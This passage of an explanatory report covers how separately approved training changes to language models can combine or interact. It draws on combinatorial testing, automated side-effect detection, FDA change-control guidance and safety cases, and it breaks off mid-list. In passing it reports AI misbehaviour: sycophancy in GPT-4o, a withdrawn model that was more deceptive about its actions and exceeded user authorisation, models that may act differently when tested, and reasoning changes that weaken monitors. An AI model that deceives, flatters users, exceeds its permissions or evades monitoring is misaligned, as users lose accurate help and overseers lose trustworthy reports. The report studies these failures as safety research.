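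Researchers have studied software faults to find out how many conditions must be present for a program to fail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analyzing scientific data, and compares the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) adds a study of network security software. The table gives the share of failures that needed no more than the stated number of parameters.

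| Parameters | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| **Up to 2** | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| **Up to 3** | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| **Up to 4** | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| **Up to 5** | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| **Up to 6** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 32% and 83% of the failures needed at least two parameters, so testing one parameter at a time would have missed them. But none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It recommends testing all combinations of four to six parameters where strong assurance is needed, but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The data are also incomplete, since only 109 of the 342 medical device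 recalls had enough detail to tell how many conditions the failure required.

These percentages describe only failures that people found. In the NASA system, 93% of those failures had one or two triggers. We can't infer from this how likely two parameters chosen at random are to interact.

Software faults may depend on so few parameters because of how software branches. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,685 conditional statements in aircraft software and found that 74% tested a single variable and 94% tested one or two. A fault inside such a branch needs only those few conditions to occur. Training has no comparable limit, because every change to the data or reward signals can affect the same model parameters, and many small effects can combine.

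Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also say that testing all small combinations would be nearly as good as testing everything if the software does not depend on complex sequences of events and its variables have only a few possible values. Model training meets neither condition, because the order of stages matters, as it did for unlearning and compression, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate can take any value in a range. Grouping similar values helps in software, but a developer would have to know in advance which learning rates behave alike.

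### Finding side effects automatically

All these calculations assume that the developer knows which behavior to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that looks for unknown differences between a model and a modified version of it. The method has three stages:

1. Group prompts by topic and collect answers to the same prompts from both models.
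2. For each group, show a language model 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ. Then give this description to a second language model, along with new answers to different prompts, and ask it to score how well each answer matches one model or the other without knowing its source. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models in a statistical test that corrects for the number of descriptions.
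3. Summarize the recurring themes and remove duplicates.

AUC measures the separation as the probability that the scores correctly order two answers, one drawn at random from each model. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Pope and colleagues first validated the method on differences they had created. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They repeated this four times for each persona, and every run produced at least one correct description of the persona from groups of prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of those groups revealed the persona. The average AUC for confirmed descriptions was 0.94 on the group of prompts that produced them and 0.88 on other groups.

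They then studied three changes to Llama models. Each comparison used 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, 50 groups of unfinished sentences and 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Values (of 135) | Sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on another model's reasoning** | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
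| **Editing ten facts** | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| **Unlearning Harry Potter** | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on reasoning stayed on the subject more often, as one might expect, but it also rejected harmful positions more consistently. The model with ten edited facts drifted toward the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because some of those facts were on related subjects. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change in this model. After unlearning, the model more often left sentences unfinished or made factual mistakes, although these effects were mild.

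The method found no confirmed differences on values after unlearning, which suggests that it doesn't readily produce false ones. But the results depend on the prompts, and Pope and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it looks at typical answers. They also limited answers to 112 tokens, so this version of the test would miss problems that appear only in long tasks.

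Each description cost about $0.09 to generate and check, so the 200 descriptions in one complete comparison cost about $18, excluding the cost of producing the answers. This low cost makes the method attractive for testing combined changes, although Pope and colleagues compared only two models at a time in their case studies.

A developer could extend the method to interactions by comparing a model with both changes A and B against the baseline and against each single-change model. A difference detected only in the combined model would not be enough to establish an interaction, because two effects that simply add up might each be too small to detect alone but large enough to detect together. Data Colada warns about the same mistake in psychology, where researchers claim an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another is not.

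A sounder version would take the descriptions from all the comparisons and use each one to score fresh answers from all four models. Suppose the average score for "excuses deception" is 10 at baseline, 14 with either change alone and 18 with both. The interaction is 18 − 14 − 14 + 10 = 0. If the combined model scores 35 instead, the interaction is 17 points. The developer would still need to run each combination with several seeds to know whether the changes or ordinary variation between runs produced this result.

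With 20 changes, comparing the combined model against each single-change model would cost about $360 at Pope and colleagues' rate, plus the cost of generating the answers. Training the models would cost far more. This extension would help a developer decide what to measure, but it wouldn't make the models much cheaper to train.

### Testing at a smaller scale

The obvious way to reduce the computation needed for training is to use smaller models. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A model one-tenth as large then needs about one-hundredth of the computation. At that size, training all 211 models in the pairwise plan would take about as much computation as two full-size runs.

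This is a good way to find interactions that also exist in small models, such as redundant data filters or one reward signal overwhelming another. It can't rule out interactions that appear only at a larger scale, such as Sengupta's kernel fault. A small model may also lack the ability that a combination of changes would damage or cause a model to misuse. For example, two changes that make deception more likely will appear harmless in a model that can't carry out a long deception.

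Training at several sizes gives better evidence than training at one. If an interaction grows steadily from the smallest model to the largest, the developer has reason to expect it at full scale. If it stays near zero, a large interaction at full scale is less likely, but one could still appear abruptly beyond the largest size tested. Interactions can also shrink with scale, so a developer who rejects every combination that fails in a small model may lose useful improvements.

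Some tests can use the full-size model without repeating all of its training, as Sengupta's check for the kernel fault did. Bordt and Pawelczyk's dependence test needs only 100 steps from a saved checkpoint, so testing all 211 pipelines this way would take about 21% as many steps as their full run. But the test only works for changes that a developer can introduce at a checkpoint, which excludes most changes to the architecture, and it misses any interaction that takes more than 100 steps to develop.

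## Why separate approval of each change does not establish that the whole is safe

Even perfectly accurate tests showing that each change alone keeps an unwanted behavior within tolerance don't establish that all the changes together will. A developer may want to rely on these separate tests because testing combinations takes so many resources, but doing so requires two further premises. The first is that many small permitted increases in the behavior can't add up to a large one. The second is that the changes can't interact to do much more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

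The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has issued guidance for manufacturers who want advance authorization for a planned series of changes to a device that uses AI. The December 2024 version recommends comparing the unmodified device with a version that has only one of the changes, doing this for each change, and then discussing how the changes affect one another and describing their cumulative impact. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also recommends an impact assessment.

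### Twenty changes against a fixed baseline

Suppose that a developer tests 20 changes separately against the original baseline. A change passes if it raises the rate of some unwanted behavior by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the interaction between any two changes adds at most 0.1 points, and that larger groups don't interact. For *n* changes, a tolerance *t* and a limit *u* on each pairwise interaction, the largest possible rise is

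**worst case = n t + ½ n(n − 1) u**

The separate effects can add 20 × 0.5 = 10 points, and the 190 pairs can add 190 × 0.1 = 19 points, so the rate could rise by 29 points even though every change passed.

Each interaction is at most a fifth of the tolerance, but with enough changes the interactions add up to more than the separate effects, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. With 11 changes, the separate effects and the interactions each total 5.5 points. With 40 changes, the separate effects total 20 points and the interactions total 78.

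Tightening the tolerance doesn't solve this. Even if no change had any effect alone, the pairs could add 19 points. To guarantee a total rise of at most 2 points, the developer could limit each separate effect to 0.05 points and each interaction to 0.005 points, but tests with 1,000 answers per model are far too noisy to confirm limits that small. The worst case also depends on the assumption about larger groups. If each of the 1,140 triples could add 0.01 points, it would rise by another 11.4 points.

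The worst case is very unlikely if the interactions have random signs. When each of the 190 interactions is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × √190, or about 1.4 points. But if 60% of the interactions are harmful, all 190 together add 3.8 points on average, and if 75% are harmful, they add 9.5. A developer who expects the interactions to cancel therefore needs a reason to believe that harmful ones aren't more common than helpful ones.

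### Testing each change on top of the others

A rolling baseline removes the need for any assumption about interactions. Let Y₀ be the original rate of the behavior and Yₖ the rate after the first *k* accepted changes. The measured effects of the 20 steps then sum to the total change:

**(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + … + (Y₂₀ − Y₁₉) = Y₂₀ − Y₀**

If each change is tested on top of all the changes accepted before it, the measured rise in the rate includes its interactions with them. The total rise is the sum of the rises at each step, because the intermediate rates cancel. If none of 20 steps raises the rate by more than 0.5 points, the total rise can't exceed 10 points, however strongly the changes interact.

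In the earlier example, two changes each raised a rate from 2% to 3% but together raised it to 12%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, both changes pass if each is tested separately against the fixed baseline. If the second is tested on top of the first, it fails because it raises the rate from 3% to 12%.

Both procedures require training 21 models, including the baseline. The sequence takes longer because the developer has to decide on one change before training the next model, while separate tests can run in parallel. The 10-point limit also applies only to the pipeline that the developer tested, so running the sequence on a small proxy model doesn't limit the rise in the large one.

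A total of 10 points may still be far too much. The developer can prevent this accumulation by comparing each new model with the original baseline as well as its predecessor.

| Model under test | Compared with | Largest possible rise after 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline plus one change** | Original baseline | 29 points |
| **All accepted changes plus a new one** | Model with the accepted changes | 10 points |
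| **All accepted changes plus a new one** | Original baseline | 0.5 points |

The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends comparing a newly modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Its separate guidance on software changes tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes "separately, as well as in aggregate", and to compare each modified device with the version the agency last cleared, so that a series of minor changes can trigger a new review.

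### Small losses that pass every test

Medical researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a gradual decline in quality across a series of approved treatments, each of which passes its trial because it is only slightly worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for updates to a diagnostic model. They tracked sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

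In one simulation, each proposed model was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two of them both measures had fallen by 0.0125. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average specificity of the final approved model. Sensitivity was almost the same.

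| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline (started at 0.79) | Rise and fall (started at 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest approved model** | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| **Original model** | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| **Every approved model so far** | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each update only with the latest model allowed performance to fall by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 that the rule permits in one step. Comparing only with the original model prevented this, but let the manufacturer lose later gains, because a model could decline far and still match a poor original. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every approved model avoided both problems, but slowed progress when every proposal was a large improvement.

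Errors in the tests also accumulate. If 20 changes are all unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Feng and colleagues adjusted their two strictest rules to account for repeated testing, but acknowledge that these rules can't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the average performance of the approved models. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

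Such adjustments also assume that the test data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. That assumption is doubtful for a chatbot because people change what they ask as the model improves.

### Approvals that lapse

A developer who tests and approves 20 changes one after another has tested 21 of the 1,048,576 pipelines that those changes could form. Undoing the latest change returns the developer to one of those 21, but undoing an earlier one usually produces a pipeline that nobody has tested.

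Suppose change A strengthens refusals and lowers the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1%. Change B then adds a reward for pleasing users and raises the rate to 1.4%, which is within tolerance. Months later, the developer removes A to save computation. The rate with B alone could be 9%, and the earlier tests would not have revealed this because they only measured B with A in place. Anthropic had a similar experience when its engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug.

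A small average effect doesn't justify removing a change either. In Sengupta's experiment, the attention gate had almost no effect on average, and with both seeds the recipe with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 recipes tested. Sengupta warns that these results don't show whether dropping the gate from that recipe would help, because the experiment didn't include the recipe with only the other four changes.

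The developer can treat a removal or alteration as the 21st change and test it on the current pipeline, so that the measured effects again sum to the total. However, no sequence of tests can limit a behavior that nobody measures.

### Evaluating the final model

Developers can reply that they don't need the effects of their changes to be additive because they evaluate the combined model directly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o updates. This is the strongest defense of separate testing, because the separate tests then only help the developer choose changes, and the evidence for safety comes from testing the final model.

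The reply is correct for any behavior that the final evaluation measures well. If the combined model's rate of harmful answers is acceptably low, it doesn't matter whether the effects of the changes added up, canceled or interacted.

The reply fails for behaviors that the evaluation measures badly or not at all, such as sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its deployment process.

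Separate tests don't fill this gap, since a developer who doesn't measure sycophancy in the final model probably didn't measure it after each change. If the developer instead reasons about each change separately, concluding that neither fresher data nor better memory should make a model flatter people, this repeats the original inference with both premises still missing. A final evaluation removes the need for those premises only for the behaviors it measures.

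An evaluation that covers the right behavior can still miss a shift if it averages that behavior's score with others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly shifted. With seven equally weighted scores, a seven-point change in one alone moves the average by only one point.

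For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the result also depended on whether step-by-step reasoning was turned on, a setting that operators can change after training. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not distinguish its behavior from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. A shift became visible when 90% was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

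The harmful data and the reasoning setting therefore interact. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose a shift that the final evaluation missed, so Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning on and off, and says that anyone reporting a test that finds no change should state how large a change it could have missed. These experiments induced the shift deliberately, so they show that an evaluation can miss such a shift but not how often this happens.

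Any such test would be unreliable if the model behaved differently on questions that look like tests. Kaplan notes this possibility and found no sign that it had affected the results, but could not rule it out. Testing each change separately with similar questions would have the same weakness.

### Small measured interactions

A second reply is that interactions are usually too small to matter. Sengupta's largest pairwise contrast stays below the study's practical threshold of 0.02 nats, even after adding the margin for noise. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten data experiments showed no clear interactions. Given this evidence, it is unreasonable to assume that two arbitrary changes will interact strongly.

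But it supports a weaker conclusion than the reply needs. Sengupta's largest interaction, measured by the four-model formula, is about 0.024 nats, which is above the threshold. Aliasing adds more doubt, because a small contrast can be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs.

The bigger problem is that Sengupta measured loss averaged over every token. Suppose an unwanted behavior depends on one token in 10,000, and two changes together raise the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, a huge increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats, about one-ninth of Sengupta's margin for noise. In Akbar's experiment, similarly, the interaction was tiny in loss but very large in retrieval accuracy.

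Measuring behavior instead of loss helps only if the average doesn't hide the cases that matter. For example, suppose a combination of changes makes a model start giving dangerous advice in 40% of conversations about one drug, and conversations about that drug make up 1% of the evaluation. The overall rate of dangerous advice rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the tolerance of 0.5. If the evaluation reflects real use, a million conversations would include 4,000 with dangerous advice about the drug. The developer would need a separate tolerance for that topic to catch the problem.

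The reply also relies on a developer's changes resembling a random sample. Some of the best evidence for additivity comes from random samples, such as the random halves of a dataset that Ilyas and colleagues used, but developers select changes because they improve the same few scores. If one of those scores is higher for models that please users, several accepted changes may all make the model more agreeable. Their side effects would then point in the same direction, and there would be little reason to expect them to cancel out.

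Selection can also help the developer, because a developer who tests combinations will reject those that lower the measured scores. The harmful interactions that remain are therefore more likely to affect behaviors that the scores don't cover. Evidence that measured interactions are small is least reassuring for those behaviors.

### When separate assessment is reasonable

Separate tests are a sensible way to reject changes. If a change does serious harm by itself, the developer can find out by training one model, before using computation to test combinations. If a combined model later fails, the results also help the developer decide which changes to investigate first.

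Separate approval can support a claim about the whole pipeline if the developer has evidence for both missing premises. This is most realistic when there are few changes and the tolerance is generous. Suppose three changes each add at most 0.1 points on their own, the interaction within each of the three pairs adds at most 0.05, and the interaction among all three adds at most 0.05. The total rise is at most 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5 points. The developer still needs evidence for the limits on the interactions, for instance from tests of similar combinations.

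That support is easier to find when the changes affect different inputs, as with small amounts of training data on unrelated topics or precise edits to separate facts. Similarly, the FDA says that a change to one part of ordinary software is less likely to disturb another if engineers planned the software as separate modules. This reasoning applies better to the code around a model than to training, where every change can affect the same parameters.

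How much testing a combination of changes needs also depends on the harm it could cause. For a change to the tone of routine answers, a developer might accept separate tests, release the model gradually and reverse the update if users complain. Reversing an update is much less useful when the harm is severe or hard to notice. If two reward signals both affect how a model treats distressed users, the developer should test the combined model, even if each signal has only a small effect separately.

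## How safety cases can account for combined changes

A developer who approves changes separately relies on assumptions about how those changes accumulate and interact, and a safety case can record those assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

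### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model rarely gives dangerous advice". Evidence is facts people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

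Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of test conversations, and a developer has separately approved 20 changes to it. The safety case for the new model might look like this:

- Claim: the new model gives dangerous advice in at most 3% of test conversations.
- Evidence: 20 test reports, each on the old model plus one change. The measured rises sum to 1 percentage point.
- Argument: the rises add up, so the new rate is 2 + 1 = 3%.

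A reviewer can see that the argument depends on additivity and that none of the 20 reports is evidence for it. Lee and colleagues summarize the usual reasoning in traditional engineering as "if all components are safe, the system is safe". Engineers can defend that reasoning when they have specified how each component behaves and how the components connect. A training change isn't a component, because it doesn't correspond to a separate part of the finished model.

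Real safety cases have many claims, which engineers often draw as a tree in goal structuring notation. The overall claim splits into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. The tree also records assumptions and context, and Paterson and colleagues point out that the arguments hold only while the context remains valid. For a language model, the context includes the exact weights, the system prompt and the tools the model can use.

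### Finding the evidence that a change invalidates

Change impact analysis means finding which claims and evidence a change invalidates. The analyst starts from the change, follows its links through the safety case's tree and marks every piece of evidence that depends on it. The developer then repeats the tests behind the marked evidence and keeps the other results.

Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, automate part of this for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They turn each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurable quantity or a logical formula and tag it with terms such as "braking time". When something changes, a database query finds the evidence with the relevant tags, and software checks whether each formula is still true. One formula states that any vehicle following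 behind keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

This method can handle an interaction if its formula includes both changed quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle moves at 1 meter per second, takes 1 second to react, and may travel at most 2 meters before it starts to brake. The distance it travels before braking is its speed multiplied by its reaction time.

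| | Reaction time of 1 second | Reaction time of 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **1 meter per second** | 1 meter | 1.5 meters |
| **1.5 meters per second** | 1.5 meters | 2.25 meters |

Each change stays within the limit on its own, but the two together exceed it. The engineer can find this out without a test drive by putting both new values into the formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a reward signal and a data filter jointly affect a language model's behavior.

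If all the evidence stays valid, Cheng and colleagues let the developer update the stored values and close the task. They add in a footnote that the argument may have gaps, so the developer may also need to repeat some of the original tests. For a language model, those gaps would include any interaction missing from the tree.

### When every change acts on the same weights

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper from Google, summarizes the difficulty as "changing anything changes everything". If the values of one of a model's inputs change, training may give different weights to all the others. The paper also applies the principle to hyperparameters, sampling methods and data selection.

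Tracing which evidence a change affects is much less useful for a large language model, because every behavioral test depends on the model's weights. Suppose a safety case has 40 pieces of evidence: 30 tests of the model's behavior and ten checks of matters such as who can copy the weights. A new data filter changes the weights, so the analyst has to mark all 30 tests as affected. Tracing rules out only the ten checks that don't depend on what the model learned.

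The analyst could shorten the list by judgment, for instance by assuming that a spam filter can't affect how the model treats distressed users. That may well be true, but the dependency graph doesn't support it, and the assumption is hard to notice because the only sign of it is a test that nobody repeated.

A change usually affects less than the principle "changing anything changes everything" implies. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten data experiments, for example, barely affected one another or the rest of the model. A developer can use the principle to identify results that might no longer hold, but not to estimate how much they have changed. A developer can therefore reasonably run a quick version of each behavioral test to look for large shifts, and save the full version for the behaviors that matter most.

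### Reassessing part of a retrained model

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety case alongside a machine-learning component in six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to checking it after installation. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, such as training a network to recognize road signs, and say that large language models are not its main focus.

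A retrained component is a new component, so current practice is to repeat the whole process. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, want the effort to be more proportionate to the size of the change. Their process has three steps:

1. Use the assumptions in the safety case to build monitors. If a speech recognizer learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect when someone else is speaking.
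2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, have experts write a change impact report on which parts of the safety case no longer hold.
3. Retrain only part of the network where possible, and repeat only the related parts of AMLAS. Developers might check the new data and labels, for instance, but not the old data or the layers they left frozen.

The saving depends on the evidence for the frozen layers remaining valid. That assumption is reasonable for claims about those layers alone, since a frozen first layer still produces the same numbers from the same image. It may not hold for claims about the network's final answer, which also depends on the retrained layers. If two data changes both affect how those layers are retrained, they can interact there.

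A model's behavior can change a lot even when its original weights stay frozen. LoRA freezes those weights and trains a small set of additional ones, yet the LoRA edits tested by Kolbeinsson and colleagues reversed almost all of one kind of unlearning. A developer who relied on the earlier test result because the original weights were unchanged would have badly misjudged the edited model's behavior.

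Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to training data can have unpredictable effects, and that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model that learns incrementally. Their proposal therefore supports monitoring assumptions more strongly than it supports continuing to rely on old behavioral evidence.

### Comparing one version with the next

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and wrote reusable outlines for common kinds of safety argument. Their outline for systems that keep changing starts with the claim that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a controlled update procedure, safety tests that show no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or another system, and live safety measurements that stay within preset limits. Records show who reviewed and approved the update.

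This argument needs no premise about interactions if U contains all the changes and the developer tests the model with all of them. But if the developer treats each change as its own update and tests it against the same old version, the argument has the same gap as before. The outline fits either practice, so a reviewer needs to check which model the developer tested.

The outline has two weaknesses. First, comparing each version with the previous one allows a slow decline over many updates, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software. Second, the outline requires that tests show no statistically significant decline, which is easiest to achieve with a small test. Lee and colleagues use a better standard in a separate outline for systems without clear right answers. The developer must show with stated confidence that any worsening is below a specified margin.

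The margin also needs a precise definition. In Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI reviewer replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers were inconsistent at a rate of 3.0%, and a human with the AI reviewer at 2.8%, a difference of −0.2 points. Lee and colleagues compare the 2.8% with a 5% threshold. As a limit on the rate itself, this threshold allows a rise of 2 points from the human baseline, but as a limit on the difference it would allow a rise of 5 points, to 8%.

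### Composition rules tested on two changes

A more ambitious idea is to calculate the safety of a combination from what is known about its parts. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, in which each safety claim is a machine-readable record. The record states the property, a description, how someone measured it, the value, the evidence and the context. Three kinds of rule connect the records:

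- Propagation calculates a new value when a process transforms something. Zhao's example merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the weighted average is (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92.
- Aggregation combines values from parallel components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, one possible rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
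- Dependency makes one claim valid only if others are. A chatbot counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search tool finds the right documents.

The weighted average works for documents because merging two collections doesn't change whether any document is accurate. The rule for voting models is less conservative than Zhao says. If the first model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and the second classifies 60 correctly, including all 20 that the first gets wrong, both are right on only 40. They disagree on the other 60, and if every tie goes to the wrong answer, the pair scores 0.4.

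Training changes are even harder to account for. In the earlier example, two changes each raised the rate of an unwanted behavior from 2% to 3% separately, but raised it to 12% together. The corresponding safety scores would be 98% at baseline, 97% with either change and 88% with both. If a deployment rule required at least 95%, the model would pass with either change but fail with both.

| How the developer gets the combined score | Score | Decision |
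|---|---|---|
| **Lower of the two single-change scores** | 97% | Approve |
| **Average of the two single-change scores** | 97% | Approve |
| **Baseline plus the two separate effects** | 96% | Approve |
| **Test of the model with both changes** | 88% | Reject |

A more complex formula wouldn't help if it used only the separate scores. It would give the same answer for these two changes as for a pair with the same separate scores whose effects add, and that additive pair would have a combined score of 96%.

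Zhao's framework lets developers choose a different rule for each way of combining components, and one of its examples suggests a suitable rule for training. A dataset may carry the claim that it contains no personal information. When a model trains on the dataset, the framework replaces that yes-or-no claim with one about how well the model resists attempts to find out what it memorized, and the developer has to measure that resistance by attacking the model. The same rule could apply to every behavioral claim, so that developers discard the calculated value and measure again whenever the weights change.

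After a change, the framework Zhao describes saves computation by rechecking only what lies downstream and loading the other results from storage. It can save computation in a chatbot that searches documents, because a new document may leave the language model unchanged. But all of a model's behavior is downstream of a training change, so having to recheck it would remove much of the saving.

The framework's live monitoring doesn't need a composition rule. In Zhao's illustration, a deployed chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. Passing 3% triggers an alert, and passing 4% automatically restores the previous version. This works whether the cause is one change, an interaction between changes or a shift in what users ask, provided that someone chose to monitor the behavior.

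### What developers require

Developers have started to write safety arguments about whole training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

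The guidelines include cleaning the training data, penalizing models that exploit their tests, and tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run.

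Reviewing the whole run avoids the weakest step in approving each change separately, because the reviewer assesses the combination that the developer will train. But a reviewer who reads the safety case before the run has to predict the result and can't check that prediction until there are checkpoints to test.

IT之家 also reports a recommendation that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring another model's answers. OpenAI's own goblin problem spread in a similar way, when outputs shaped by one reward became training examples for later models. Dependency tracing can't predict how such data will affect a new model, but it can show which models need to be checked again.

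OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described safety reviews that take place before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the "combined protections" are sufficient. These include sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and monitors, which look for unsafe behavior in its reasoning and actions.

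Protections can interact with training changes too. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 5% of those cases, so 5 in 10,000 tasks contain undetected misbehavior. One change doubles the rate of misbehavior, which alone would raise the number to 10. Another makes the model's reasoning less informative, so the monitor misses 20% of cases, which alone would raise it to 20. Adding the two increases to the original 5 gives 25, but the actual number with both changes is 40. A developer who tests training changes and monitors in separate reviews could underestimate the combined effect.

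Comparing whole models has already led OpenAI to withhold one release, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often went beyond what users had authorized. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing which changes were responsible or whether they had interacted.

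### Triggers for accumulated change

A developer also needs a rule for when many small changes together require a new assessment. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's abilities.

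The six-month rule guards against accumulated changes without requiring anyone to add up their effects or estimate how they interact. It is crude because the deadline is the same however much has changed, and harmful changes could combine well before then. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in force since February 2026, relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess current risks. A Risk Report can cover accumulated changes if its evidence comes from the current model, with all those changes combined.

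OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The fixed interval is useful because a team may judge each of 20 changes too small to require a revision, even when their combined effect is large enough to require one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

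A capability threshold is a poor trigger for reviewing changes in a model's behavior. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports an OpenAI proposal that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The level would depend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a direct function of average loss, so it can also hide large changes on rare tokens. In the earlier example, where two changes raised the loss on one token in 10,000 by 5 nats, perplexity would rise by only 0.05%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

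### A repaired argument for one release

These ideas can be combined into an argument that doesn't depend on additivity. Suppose that a developer wants to release a chatbot with six changes: a reward signal from user ratings, memory of past conversations, examples of the model correcting mistaken users, fresher web text, a stricter spam filter and faster code. One behavior of concern is agreeing with a user's false medical statement. The safety case for that behavior could make four claims:

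1. The model with all six changes agrees with false medical statements in at most 4% of test conversations.
2. Its rate is at most 1 percentage point above that of a fixed reference model.
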